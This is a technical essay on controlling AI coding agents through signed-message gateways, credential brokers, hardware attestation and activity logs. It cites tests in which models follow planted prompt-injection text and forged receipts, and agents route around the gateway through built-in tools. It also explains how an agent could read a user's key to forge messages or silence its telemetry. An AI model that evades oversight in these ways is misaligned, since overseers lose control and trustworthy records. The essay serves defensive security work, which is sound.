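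## aiAuthZ: signed messages and an authorization gateway on another machine

GitHub can refuse a push because the shared branch is on its own server. Many services that agents use have no comparable rule. A payment service, for example, may accept any request with a valid key, regardless of the amount or who asked for it. An authorization gateway is a separate server that adds the missing check. It receives an agent's tool calls and refuses those that the organization's policy forbids.

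*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, preprint, July 2026) describes a gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent cannot read or change the policy. But the gateway can allow or deny only the tool calls that the agent's program sends to it, and in Kodathala's tests, some agents bypassed it.

### Who sent the message

A language model receives its user's instructions, web pages and other people's messages as text. If someone in a shared channel claims to be the agent's owner, the model has no reliable way to check. In aiAuthZ, each user shares a secret key with the gateway, and the user's software signs every message they send with that key.

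The signature is a keyed message code called HMAC-SHA256. It combines the key with a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint. The code covers five fields:

$$\text{code} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}\big(\text{key},\ [\text{user},\ \text{session},\ \text{SHA-256}(\text{content}),\ \text{nonce},\ \text{time}]\big)$$

The session identifies the conversation, and the nonce is a random number used only once. The user's software and the gateway write the fields in the same order and format, because a single extra space would produce a different code.

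### One message, sent three times

At 10:00:00 a developer asks her agent how many customers renewed last month. Her software signs the message, and the gateway receives it two seconds later. The gateway first checks that the message is no more than 300 seconds old, the default limit. It then computes the code itself and compares it with the one sent with the message. Finally, it checks that it has not seen the nonce before. The message passes all three checks, and the gateway records the nonce.

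An attacker who has captured the message sends it again at 10:02. The unchanged message is still recent and its code is still correct, but the gateway rejects it because its nonce has already been used. At 10:07 the message is 420 seconds old, so another copy fails the time check. The attacker cannot insert a later time or a new nonce without the key, because the code would no longer match.

The time limit also lets the gateway delete old nonces, since it would reject the expired messages that used them anyway. Kodathala warns that a company running several copies of the gateway must give them a shared list of nonces. Otherwise, an attacker could replay a message to a copy that has not received it.

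The gateway ties each session to the sender of the first message it accepts and rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Every tool call must cite the identifier of the latest accepted message. That message stays active for a limited time, so the agent can't act indefinitely without a new verified message.

The signature covers the developer's message but not the tool calls that follow. If the model responds to her question about renewals by trying to delete the customer table, the active message is still valid, and only the policy can stop the call.

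### Role, arguments and rate

The gateway applies the policy in three steps. It first checks the user's role, which is owner, member, guest or system. The policy lists the roles that may use each tool, and by default the gateway denies any tool that the policy does not mention.

Next, it checks the call's arguments. The policy can restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data a call may write. For example, a member may have permission to fetch web pages, but if the list of permitted addresses is empty, the agent cannot use that tool to send data to an outside site.

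Finally, the gateway counts permitted calls and refuses any above the tool's limit. It does not count the calls it denies, so an attacker cannot use up the allowance with forbidden requests.

The policy that comes with aiAuthZ reserves shell, file and email tools for owners. If a company made its developers members under this policy, their coding agents could do little, so the company would have to write its own policy.

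Other projects propose similar checks. The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* describes a standard for authorizing every MCP message before a tool runs, based on the user, the agent and the relationship between them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a gateway that also filters replies and can remove rows and fields from a database's answer before the agent receives it. A company could then let an agent see what customers bought but not their names.

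### Fifteen models and eight attacks

Kodathala first tested how often models refuse harmful requests without a gateway. The eight attack scenarios came from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents and documenting their failures. Kodathala ran each scenario five times on each of 15 models, varying the amount of randomness in their answers, and counted a scenario as refused only if the model never proposed the dangerous tool call.

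Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused only three. Qwen3 Max had a lower refusal rate, but it completed only half of the scenarios. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused four of the eight. A separate classifier for harmful content flagged only four, because the attacks read like ordinary requests.

The gateway blocked every dangerous call from every model. This outcome was certain because Kodathala treated every request as coming from a non-owner, and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the benefit is that the company gets the same result whichever model it uses. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which appears not to include the time a call needs to reach another machine.

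### What the identity check adds

*Agents of Chaos* describes 11 incidents, and Kodathala considers nine of them within the gateway's scope. Seven involve identity or permission, and two involve excessive use of resources. The full design blocked all nine, while a version without identity checks blocked four.

In the other five, the attacker poses as the owner and asks for something the owner might legitimately need, such as a shell command. A policy that cannot tell the attacker from the owner has to either allow or forbid the command for both. Kodathala wrote the simplified version for this comparison, modeling it on a system called the Open Agent Passport, so the score of four out of nine does not measure how well that system's own software works.

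The identity check adds much less on a developer's laptop, where the developer is normally the only person giving the agent instructions. When the agent reads a web page that contains planted text, her message is active, so any resulting tool call has her authority. Kodathala says that only the limits on arguments and rates apply in this case.

A test with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, is closer to the laptop case. Two models worked on banking tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. Each condition had 20 pairs of tasks and attacks. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients, and it blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. Kodathala attributes this result to the list of recipients, so any reliable check with the same list would have worked as well.

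The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. When there was no attack, both models completed all their tasks without the gateway but only 80 percent with it. No attacks succeeded against the unprotected models, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. With a method that marks outside text as untrusted, two of 20 attacks succeeded against one model.

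Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data inside otherwise harmless logs of different lengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction when the log had 500 tokens (words or parts of words), but tried to follow it at every longer length tested. Across five models, the gateway blocked all 12 attempts because its decision did not depend on the surrounding text.

Kodathala designed the gateway and ran all of these tests, but released the code and the models' transcripts so others can check the results. Kodathala did not compare the gateway with an equally strict policy inside the agent's program, so the tests do not measure how much security the separate machine adds.

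### When the agent never asks the gateway

The most important result came from tests with two agent programs that kept their own shell, file and web tools. Kodathala connected the gateway to them as an additional source of tools, but the models carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never called the gateway.

No request had reached the gateway, so it had not made a wrong decision. The agent had two ways to act and only one included a check, as in Gemini CLI, where the shell could make writes that the file tool blocked.

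In another test, OpenClaw ran with the gateway on a separate virtual machine. After a non-owner sent a signed message, the gateway denied a shell call that arrived through MCP. This confirms that the gateway can refuse a call over a network, but not that an agent will send all its calls to the gateway.

By default, aiAuthZ also returns only a verdict, and the agent's program carries out permitted calls. It reports a denial as an error so that the program cannot mistake it for a result. A modified program could ignore the error and make the call anyway if it had the necessary access. In an optional mode, the gateway itself forwards permitted calls to the service.

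Kodathala offers a scanner that checks the agent's configuration and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. This catches an administrator's oversight, but someone who controls the laptop can turn the tools back on after the scan. A stronger setup denies the agent access to the host's files and puts it on an internal network where the gateway is the only way out. A coding agent would then need a separate copy of the project to work on.

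*Stop Means Stop* makes a similar distinction between networks and files. The operating system can force all of an agent's network traffic through a gate, but the agent can also affect files and other programs on the same machine, and these effects need their own limits.

### Keeping credentials behind the gateway

Kodathala considers credential brokering the strongest remedy. The gateway stores the keys for outside services, and the agent refers to each key by a placeholder. When the gateway permits a call, it replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. An agent that uses its built-in shell instead can still send a request to the service, but it doesn't have the key.

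Ordinary keys don't provide this protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that anyone who has a static API key can use it, and that the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on a group of agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found keys in startup scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user could read. The remedy was to put a proxy beside each agent to add the key to outgoing requests. Someone who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

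A broker can also run on the user's own machine. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes one that offers the agent narrowly defined actions, such as a particular kind of web request, instead of a key. This broker needs protection from the agent, because Li and colleagues found that a process could read secrets from another process of the same user. Running the broker under a separate account could provide that protection, but a developer with administrator rights could still access the keys. A broker on another machine avoids this problem.

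Brokering works only if the agent cannot find another valid credential, as with narrow credentials on GitHub. The company therefore has to remove the developer's own database password from the laptop or make the database reject it.

Brokering also does nothing for local files, which the agent can read without a key from the gateway.

| What the agent tries to do | With the database key on the laptop | With the key only behind the gateway |
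|---|---|---|
| Query the customer database | It can connect directly | It has to use the gateway |
| Read a customer export on the laptop | It can read the file | It can read the file |
| Upload the export to an unknown website | It can upload the file | It can upload the file |

To stop the agent from reading or uploading the export, the company needs a sandbox or has to keep the file off the laptop.

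Even for remote services, hiding the key does not by itself prevent harmful actions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that an agent without any secret can still request a destructive operation it has permission to perform. Brokering forces the agent to use the gateway, but the gateway's policy still has to refuse the harmful request.

It also makes the gateway a more valuable target, and Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats the design. *Bounded Agents* (2026) recommends that services keep their own access checks behind the gateway. A single shared credential would weaken those checks, because a service needs to know whom the gateway is acting for to apply different rules to different users.

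### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport avoids the problem with built-in tools by putting the check inside the agent's program. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents it as a specification with adapters for Claude Code, OpenClaw and other agents. A hook runs before every tool call and requests a decision from a policy engine. The engine checks the call against a "passport", a signed list of what the agent may do and within what limits. If no decision arrives, the program blocks the call by default.

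The policy can include business rules that a sandbox cannot enforce. Suppose an agent may spend at most $100 at a time but tries to make a $500 payment. A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service would let the request through, while the passport's spending limit would block it.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money. They succeeded in 74.6 percent of 788 attempts at the easiest level and in none of 879 at the hardest. The policy engine was active at both levels, but the easiest level's policy allowed transfers to anyone, up to high limits, while the hardest level's allowed no payments at all. The drop therefore reflects the difference between a permissive policy and a total ban, rather than the effect of adding the policy engine.

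A later study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), provides a better comparison. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made forbidden transfers in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let permitted payments through in 25,370 of those 69,297 runs.

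The 140 transfers came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. Since attempts from the same session are often alike, Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty by session and puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.38 percent.

Most of the successful attacks used a forged receipt, a message that looked like output from the agent's verification tool and showed the recipient as approved. Seven of the models made a forbidden transfer after such a message. The policy engine ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the list, so the forgery did not affect its decision.

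This is good evidence that a simple check can stop a deceived model, at least for payments in a simulated bank. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software, but also released the data needed to recompute the main results.

The test did not cover someone who controls the agent's program. Uchibeke assumes that the program always calls the hook, and Rashidi also notes that the reported drop depends on this assumption. So even with the policy engine on a distant server, the control is soft against a developer who controls her laptop, unless the payment service requires proof that the engine approved the request.

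### Enforcement that nobody has proved correct

A gateway can also fail because of mistakes in its own code. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems and found that 11 define policies in a mathematically precise way and 12 enforce policies without relying on a model's judgment. None had formally verified enforcement, which requires a mathematical proof that the code applies the policy correctly to every possible input.

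The systems may still work in practice, and aiAuthZ passes all 58 of its automated tests, but tests can cover only a limited number of cases. Michael and Roesner argue that a proof would be worth the effort because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent system, and a proof about that part could protect against mistakes in the rest.

They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the settings did not always work as their names suggested. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for an email tool, but the agent created a draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

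A proof about the gateway's code would not show that every action reaches the gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026) gives an example from an experimental operating system for agents. Its author first claimed that the system checked all 123 paths by which an agent could act, but withdrew the claim after measuring them and disclosed six unchecked paths.

### A disloyal user with a valid key

Kodathala's threat model covers people who impersonate a user or plant text for the agent to read, but not an owner who does harm within her own permissions. Of the systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, they name only GuardAgent as addressing malicious users, and GuardAgent defines no threat model.

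Suppose the developer wants customer records that company policy forbids her to see. Her signature is valid, so she passes the identity check. But the gateway will refuse the query if her role does not permit it, and she cannot query the database directly if only the gateway has a credential for it. Deleting the agent or writing her own program to contact the gateway will not change the result. As long as she does not administer the gateway or the database, the control is hard against her.

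If her job requires access to the records, the gateway has to let some queries through. A rate limit may slow her down, but she can still collect the table over several days using queries that each follow the rules. Uchibeke describes the same weakness for payments, where someone can split a large transfer into several small ones. To catch this, the gateway would need to track the total over time, but the first version of the passport's specification checks each call separately.

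The gateway could still enforce a stricter rule for the agent than for the developer. The design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* identifies the agent through the platform instead of the agent's own request, and the agent's policy can only narrow what its owner may do. This protects the records from an accident or an outsider's instructions if the agent cannot use the developer's credentials. The developer can still fetch the records herself and give them to the agent.

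### An agent that can read the user's key

In Kodathala's design, the agent's host does not hold the keys that sign messages. Signing messages on a separate device could meet this condition. But a developer who types her requests into a terminal on her laptop will probably have the signing software there too, under the same account as the agent. If the key is in a file that her account can read, the agent may be able to read it too.

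It could then write a message in her name, add a new nonce and the current time, and calculate a correct code. The gateway would accept the message because it only checks that the sender has the key. The agent could keep its session active overnight without waiting for the developer to write anything.

The agent would still have only the developer's permissions, so the stolen key would not give it access to the customer database if her role forbids that. An outsider who steers the agent into sending the key elsewhere may be able to impersonate her from another machine, if they can reach the gateway and use whatever credential it requires from an agent's program. Replay protection would not stop them, because their messages would be new rather than copies of earlier ones.

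The gateway's records would also list the developer as the sender. The gateway links the records with hashes to make later edits detectable, but the hashes do not show who used the key. Kodathala acknowledges that, because the gateway shares the key, the record cannot prove to an outside party who signed a message. A private key held only by the user would rule out the operator as the signer, but not an agent that can read the key.

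*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware and having a person approve individual actions. The approval matters because an agent could otherwise use a key without copying it, by having the hardware sign messages.

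## Hardware-backed proof of a device's identity and state

A server can check a user's login, but a company may also care which machine and software the login comes from. Suppose it wants the developer to be able to read customer records only from her company laptop, and only while the laptop runs approved software. The database can't rely on the name and version that the client reports, because a modified client can report the same ones as the approved client. They are no better as evidence than the host names that Codex uses to choose a policy.

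Attestation replaces the client's own report of its identity and state with evidence signed by the machine's hardware. Many laptops contain a security chip for this purpose, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It holds keys that no program can export, and it keeps a record of the software that started the machine. Apple's computers have a protected processor, the Secure Enclave, which can also hold keys.

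### A key that never leaves the chip

The chip generates a pair of keys and releases only the public one. A program that needs a signature sends the data to the chip, which signs it with the private key and returns the result. A server that knows the public key can send the laptop a random challenge, and a correct signature shows that this chip signed it.

Cloudflare's *Hardware-backed registration* describes how Cloudflare issues a certificate for the key in a laptop's chip when the laptop registers, then rejects requests that come without the matching certificate. A thief who copies the laptop's API token to another computer can't use it there. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* describes a similar protection for website logins. The site gives Chrome short-lived cookies, and Chrome has to prove that it still has the key when one expires. Tying a token to the machine that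 requested it, as Thakker advises, would work in much the same way.

An agent might read the key file under aiAuthZ, but it cannot copy a key held in the chip. It may still be able to use that key, because the developer's own software runs under her account and needs the chip's signatures. Smallstep, which issues certificates to devices, tells Linux users that whoever runs its program needs read and write access to the TPM. Unless something else restricts the key, an agent running under the same account can also request a signature, and the chip cannot check what the signature is for.

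An outsider who steers the agent can therefore act in the developer's name while the agent is running on her laptop. But he can't move the key to his own machine and continue the attack from there, so the company can end it by disconnecting her laptop.

A system can also require a fingerprint or a PIN each time a program uses the key. This works well for rare actions such as a large payment. A coding agent makes many tool calls, so users would probably approve these requests as carelessly as they approve ordinary prompts.

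### Measured startup

The second service uses special memory in the TPM called platform configuration registers. Programs cannot write a value of their choice into these registers. They can only add a measurement, usually a hash of the software that is about to start. Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices* gives the rule:

$$\text{new value} = \text{HASH}(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

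The two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. The register stays the same size no matter how many measurements the TPM adds.

Suppose a laptop starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel. The register begins at zero. The first stage measures the bootloader as $b$, and the bootloader measures the kernel as $k$:

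$$r_1 = \text{HASH}(0 \,\|\, b), \qquad r_2 = \text{HASH}(r_1 \,\|\, k)$$

Now suppose someone has replaced the bootloader with a modified one. The first stage measures it before starting it and gets a different value, $b'$, so the register holds $r_1'$ instead of $r_1$. The modified bootloader can then start a modified kernel but record the approved kernel's measurement $k$. The register will still end at $\text{HASH}(r_1' \,\|\, k)$, which differs from $r_2$. To hide the change, the bootloader would have to find a measurement that takes the register from $r_1'$ to $r_2$, which a good hash function makes infeasible. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the calculation runs in only one direction, so nobody can remove a measurement afterwards.

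The method depends on each stage measuring the next one before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues; Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 9334), the standard description of attestation, states that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so other components have to supply them. Nothing measures the first stage, so the company has to trust whoever made it. An attacker who could change that stage could make every later measurement false.

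The company also needs to know which values to expect. Intel describes a register whose value depends only on the version of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. An administrator can read the value from one clean laptop and use it for every other laptop with that version. But a firmware update changes the value, and if the administrator doesn't add the new one to the list in time, the company locks out the employees who updated promptly.

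### From challenge to decision

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three main roles. The attester, here the developer's laptop, produces evidence, and the verifier checks it. The relying party, here the database, decides what to allow.

When the laptop requests access, the verifier sends it a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with its register values, and the laptop returns the signed report. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a known chip and that the nonce is the one it just sent. It then compares the registers with its list of expected values, which RFC 9334 calls reference values. If everything matches, the verifier signs a result, and the database applies its own rule to that result and to the developer's login before returning her rows. If she had started the laptop with a modified kernel, the registers would not have matched and the database would have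 denied access.

The verifier picks the nonce, unlike in aiAuthZ, so the laptop cannot prepare a signed report in advance. This stops the user from saving a good report and sending it after installing a modified kernel.

The chip's manufacturer can vouch that a key belongs to a genuine chip, but that isn't enough to grant access, because anyone can buy a laptop with a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants to admit only its own devices, so the verifier needs a list of those devices' keys. They also point out that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that software cannot.

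The laptop can fetch a result from the verifier and show it to several servers (the passport model), or each server can forward the laptop's evidence to the verifier (the background-check model). A cached result still works during a verifier outage, but the laptop may have changed since the result was issued. Under RFC 9334, the relying party, here the server, doesn't treat a machine as compliant until it has a valid result, so attestation fails closed.

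Altering the programs on her laptop doesn't help the developer here, because the server makes the decision and she cannot use software to make the chip sign false register values. This is hard enforcement against her, but only with respect to which machine is making the request and how it started.

### What happens after startup

A successful attestation does not show what the laptop has done since it started. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that the measurements may be much older than the signature. A laptop that has been running for three weeks still reports the measurements from its last startup, signed together with today's nonce.

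Startup measurements cover almost nothing that a coding agent does, because an approved kernel can run harmful scripts as well as harmless ones. If planted text gets the agent to upload a customer export, the startup registers do not change, and the laptop still passes its next attestation.

The company could lengthen the chain by having the kernel measure an application before starting it, which RFC 9334 describes as adding another set of claims to the evidence. The database could then check that an unmodified copy of Claude Code had started, which would catch a developer who had removed its permission checks. However, an unmodified copy can still carry out bad instructions. The measurement also doesn't show that this copy sent the query, since another program on the same laptop could have sent it. Measuring every program would help, but a developer compiles new software all day, and nobody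 can list the expected measurements of those programs in advance.

Arthur and Challener mention that a TPM can restrict the use of other objects based on the registers. The company could store the database key so that the chip blocks its use after a modified startup. This ties the key to the state of the machine as well as to the chip. But the registers describe the machine as a whole, so once the approved kernel is running, any program with access to the key can use it.

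Attestation is more useful when the approved system itself restricts the user. Suppose device management denies the developer administrator rights, and the operating system runs only permitted programs. She might try to escape these limits by booting the laptop into a different operating system or by using her work login on her personal computer. Attestation lets the database refuse access in both cases. The restrictions still have to work, and a mistake in their settings may never appear in the registers.

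### Ceros: agent sessions tied to a device key

Ceros, a product from the login company Beyond Identity, applies hardware-held keys to coding agents. The developer installs a small program and starts Claude Code through it. According to Beyond Identity's *Your First 5 Minutes with Ceros*, the program then collects information about the laptop, including whether disk encryption, Secure Boot and security software are on. It also records the chain of programs that launched the agent and checks each one's signature. These steps take less than 250 milliseconds in total. Ceros signs the information and sends it with every request the agent makes.

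SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agents access outside services with a device-bound passkey, a credential that cannot leave the machine. Beyond Identity says that a private key in the TPM or Secure Enclave has to sign every API call, so nobody can copy the credential even from a compromised agent. The claim about copying is sound, but as with any key in a chip, a compromised agent may still be able to use the credential on the machine.

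Ceros also lets administrators block unapproved MCP servers, restrict tools by their arguments and prevent sessions from starting on laptops without disk encryption. A promotional article in The Hacker News says Ceros keeps checking the laptop during a session, so it can react if someone turns off the security software. According to Digital IT News' *Ceros Launches Trust Layer for Autonomous AI Agents*, Ceros can raise an alert, reduce what the session may do or end it. Repeated checks can catch some changes made after startup, which measured startup alone would miss.

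A hardware signature on a list of settings shows which laptop signed the list, but not that the list was true when a program wrote it. In Beyond Identity's walkthrough, the Ceros program runs on the laptop under the developer's account, and she starts it from the command line. The walkthrough lists Secure Boot among the settings the program collects, but does not describe a signed report of the startup registers. A modified program could report that disk encryption is on and have the chip sign that. RFC 9334 avoids this problem by having an earlier layer measure each later one, so that software does not normally make claims about itself.

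A determined developer can also start Claude Code without Ceros, so the rules about local files and shell commands are soft against that developer. Beyond Identity's *Introducing the Agentic AI Trust Layer, Now Open for Public Preview* says that installing the program is the entire setup and that its designers wanted "the path of least resistance" to be the secure one. That is a good aim for careless users, who have no reason to avoid a tool that doesn't slow them down.

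Ceros can be harder to avoid when she uses remote services. If the customer database accepts only requests signed with the hardware-held key, she cannot connect from her personal laptop, and neither can a thief with a stolen password. She could still reach the database from the registered laptop without Ceros if other programs can use the key. Beyond Identity's package page, *@beyondidentity/ceros-cli*, describes the program as both the command-line interface and the authenticator, so a buyer should first ask whether other programs can use the key. Tech Jacks Solutions noted at the product's launch that no third party had evaluated how well Ceros's identity checks work, and recommended asking for independent test results.

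### Omega: moving the agent to an attested cloud machine

A company can avoid many of these difficulties by running the agent on a cloud server instead of the user's machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) presents Omega, a system that does this with hardware protection.

Omega uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company cannot read it. A graphics processor with similar protection runs the language model. The virtual machine has three privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the software as it starts. The orchestrator runs at the next level, launching the agents and enforcing their policies. The agents run at the lowest level and have no direct network access, so every message to a tool or another agent passes through the orchestrator.

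Before sending any data, the user attests the platform with a nonce. The signed report also includes a hash of a public key that Omega has just created, and the user encrypts her requests with a secret derived from that key exchange. These steps are needed because a genuine report alone would not show that the machine that produced it is also receiving her data.

After each task, Omega returns another report that covers the agent's code, the model, the policy, the request and the result. This report covers much more than a laptop's startup registers can show. Omega measures only what is new and reuses earlier measurements for the rest. It attests the orchestrator, which also checks the agent's actions, so evidence that the right orchestrator started is also evidence that it applied the policy, provided that its code is correct.

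Bodea and colleagues measured the costs on a server with AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per turn, compared with agents in ordinary containers | 36 percent longer |
| Time per turn, compared with agents in ordinary virtual machines | 7 percent longer |
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attesting an agent | 1.6 seconds |
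| Checking one action against the policy | 39.8 milliseconds |

Omega can cache many of the attestation results, so users would not wait 25 seconds for every task. Putting several agents in one confidential machine also made turns 5 to 20 percent faster than giving each agent its own.

These figures come from an incomplete prototype. It still lacked the design's most distinctive protection, the hardware separation of the three privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the trusted startup. They estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time, which may well be right.

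Bodea and colleagues also tried five kinds of attack, in which planted text told the agent to leak data, repeat a purchase or misuse a tool. Between 90 and 100 percent of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none did with one. For one kind, the policy worked by asking the user to confirm the action. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies to stop them, so the result shows that the orchestrator enforces a suitable rule, but it is weak evidence that a company would have written that rule beforehand. The attacks also lowered the best model's rate of correct tool calls from 99 percent to 71.2 percent. With the policy on, the rate under attack was 81 percent.

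Omega's threat model is nearly the reverse of a company's threat model for its employees. Omega protects the user from the cloud company and from other parties' software, and it lets her submit a policy with her request. A company that wanted to limit her would have to set the policy itself, perhaps through the policy that the agent's provider registers. The policy would then be hard against her as well as against the agent, as a gateway's policy is.

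A drawback of moving the agent is that, for coding work, the project has to move too. If the agent instead accesses the laptop remotely, part of the original problem remains. In one of the paper's examples, a cloud agent uses a file tool on the user's computer and tries to plant a backdoor in a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Omega's policy can forbid that write. But the policy wouldn't cover a second agent running on the laptop, so the services that hold the data still have to refuse requests from outside the attested platform.

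### Online games

Game companies have faced a similar opponent for much longer. A player who cheats usually owns and administers the computer, and the company wants only unmodified copies of the game to connect to its servers. Since 2021, Riot Games has required a TPM and Secure Boot from players who run *Valorant* on Windows 11. With Secure Boot, the firmware refuses to start a bootloader that lacks an approved signature, whereas measured startup lets the software run and records it.

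The requirement makes it harder for a cheat to load before the operating system and hide from the game's protection. But players still met cheaters in the August 2025 test version of *Battlefield 6*, which also required Secure Boot. A cheat can work through the approved system, or run on a second computer that watches the screen and controls the mouse. Similarly, the developer can pass records from an approved laptop to an agent elsewhere.

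Game companies also have an easier task because they need to protect only one program, whose correct form they know, and can run monitoring software that looks for other programs interfering with it. A coding agent routinely writes and starts programs that nobody has seen before. The server's power to refuse access is the part of the games approach that carries over best to agents. A player who won't meet the requirements can keep her computer as it is, but the server won't let her join the match.

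### The cost to the machine's owner

That refusal is also the main objection to attestation. Birkholz and colleagues state that a device's owner often must not be able to change or extract its attestation keys, because she could otherwise forge evidence. One of their examples is a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customer who bought the device.

The objection has little force on a company laptop, because the company owns the machine and an employee who dislikes its rules can do her private work on another one. It is much stronger if the company wants to attest her personal laptop. She might run a version of Linux that she compiled herself and keeps up to date. The verifier has no expected value for it, so the server would refuse her just as it would refuse someone whose machine has malware. If banks and other important services did the same, the companies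 that maintain the lists of expected values would in effect decide which systems people could use.

If the owner could make the chip sign whatever she liked, she would regain control, but servers could no longer rely on the evidence. The conflict is therefore hard to remove by better engineering.

Privacy is an easier problem to solve. Evidence can reveal a lot about a machine and its user, and an attacker who learns that a laptop runs weak firmware can target that weakness. Birkholz and colleagues describe a method called direct anonymous attestation, which proves only that a machine belongs to a large group. It would suit a website that checks whether a visitor's computer is in good order, but not a company that needs to recognize one employee's laptop, because the method hides the laptop's identity.

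The same technology can also serve the user, as in Omega, where she checks the cloud provider's machine before trusting it with her data. Attesting personal laptops to limit agents seems a bad trade-off, because the owner gives up control over what software she can start and the company still learns almost nothing about what an agent does afterwards. Lending her a managed laptop, or running the agent on the company's own machine, would give the company more control and leave her computer alone.

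## Activity logs: what monitoring can and cannot show

Attestation shows a company how a laptop started, but very little about what an agent did on it afterwards. To find that out, the company needs a log, a record of events in the order they happened. A log doesn't block anything, so it is not an enforcement point. It can prompt someone to disconnect a laptop or cancel a credential only if it contains the relevant event, so its value depends on who can keep events out of it.

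### One upload in three logs

Suppose a developer downloads a repository that an outsider has tampered with and asks Claude Code to run the tests. The tests start a script that uploads an export of customer records from her laptop to an unknown website.

Claude Code can send telemetry, which is records of its own activity, to a collector that the user's company runs. According to Anthropic, these records cover prompts, tool calls and permission decisions, but leave out the text of prompts and commands by default. Suppose Claude Code runs a shell command that starts some tests, and a script in those tests uploads data. By default, the security team can see that a shell command ran, how long it took and that it succeeded. If the company turns on tool details, the team can also see the command itself. The upload doesn't appear in the records with either setting, because the script made it without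 a tool call.

A security monitor on the laptop gets its information from the operating system rather than from the agent. Companies install such monitors mainly to find malware. The monitors typically record which program started which, along with some file and network activity. A monitor could show that Claude Code started the tests, which started the script, which contacted the website. It would not normally record the developer's prompt, so the team might not know what she had asked for.

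The third log is on Anthropic's server. Claude Code sends the prompt and the command's output there because the model needs them as input, and Anthropic keeps a transcript for enterprise customers. The transcript contains the request to run the tests and whatever the tests printed. The file itself went only to the attacker's server, so the transcript won't show the upload unless the script printed something about it.

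| Log | What it covers | Who can silence it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's telemetry | Prompts, tool calls and permission decisions | The user, unless managed settings prevent it; anyone who can replace the program |
| A security monitor on the laptop | Programs, files and connections, whichever agent is running | An administrator of the laptop |
| A server's records | Requests that reach the server | An administrator of the server; a user can avoid them by using another service |

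### Turning off the agent's telemetry

An administrator can put the collector's address in Claude Code's managed settings, and the program then removes any competing address the developer has set. Before version 2.1.217, developers could still redirect one type of record to their own collector.

An administrator can fix the address where Claude Code sends activity records, but that does not guarantee that the records are sent there. Anthropic warns that a developer can still turn off a type of record, or print it on her screen instead, unless the administrator also fixes the setting that selects where each type goes.

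A repository's settings file can also turn off a type of record, although it cannot turn telemetry on or choose where it is sent. This restriction stops projects from collecting developers' prompts. But an outsider who can plant a settings file in a repository can turn off part of the log. The same managed setting prevents this.

Codex offers less protection here. OpenAI's June 2026 documentation lists the telemetry destination among the managed defaults, so users can change it during a session.

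Telemetry is soft enforcement against a determined developer, even when every setting is locked. The developer can run a modified copy of the program that omits or invents events, or a different agent that sends the collector nothing.

The records may also fail to identify the developer. If she signs in with a Claude account, each event includes her email address. If she uses an API key or a cloud provider, Claude Code supplies only installation and session identifiers, so Anthropic advises administrators to add the user's identity. In either case, the log attributes the agent's actions to her because the agent has no account of its own.

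### Recording changes to the settings

Someone who wants to escape a policy may start by editing the settings, so those edits are worth recording. Claude Code's ConfigChange hook runs when a configuration file changes during a session. If the agent edits the project's settings to allow a forbidden command, the hook can log the edit and keep it from taking effect in the running session.

The hook can only log changes to managed policy. Anthropic says Claude Code ignores any attempt to block them, so that the organization's settings always take effect. Otherwise, a developer could write a hook that rejected every new rule from her employer.

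The hook also misses some changes. It runs when someone edits a managed policy file on the laptop, but not when policy arrives from Anthropic's server or when an administrator changes the macOS managed preferences or the Windows registry. It doesn't run while Claude Code is closed, so a developer can edit a file between sessions without triggering it.

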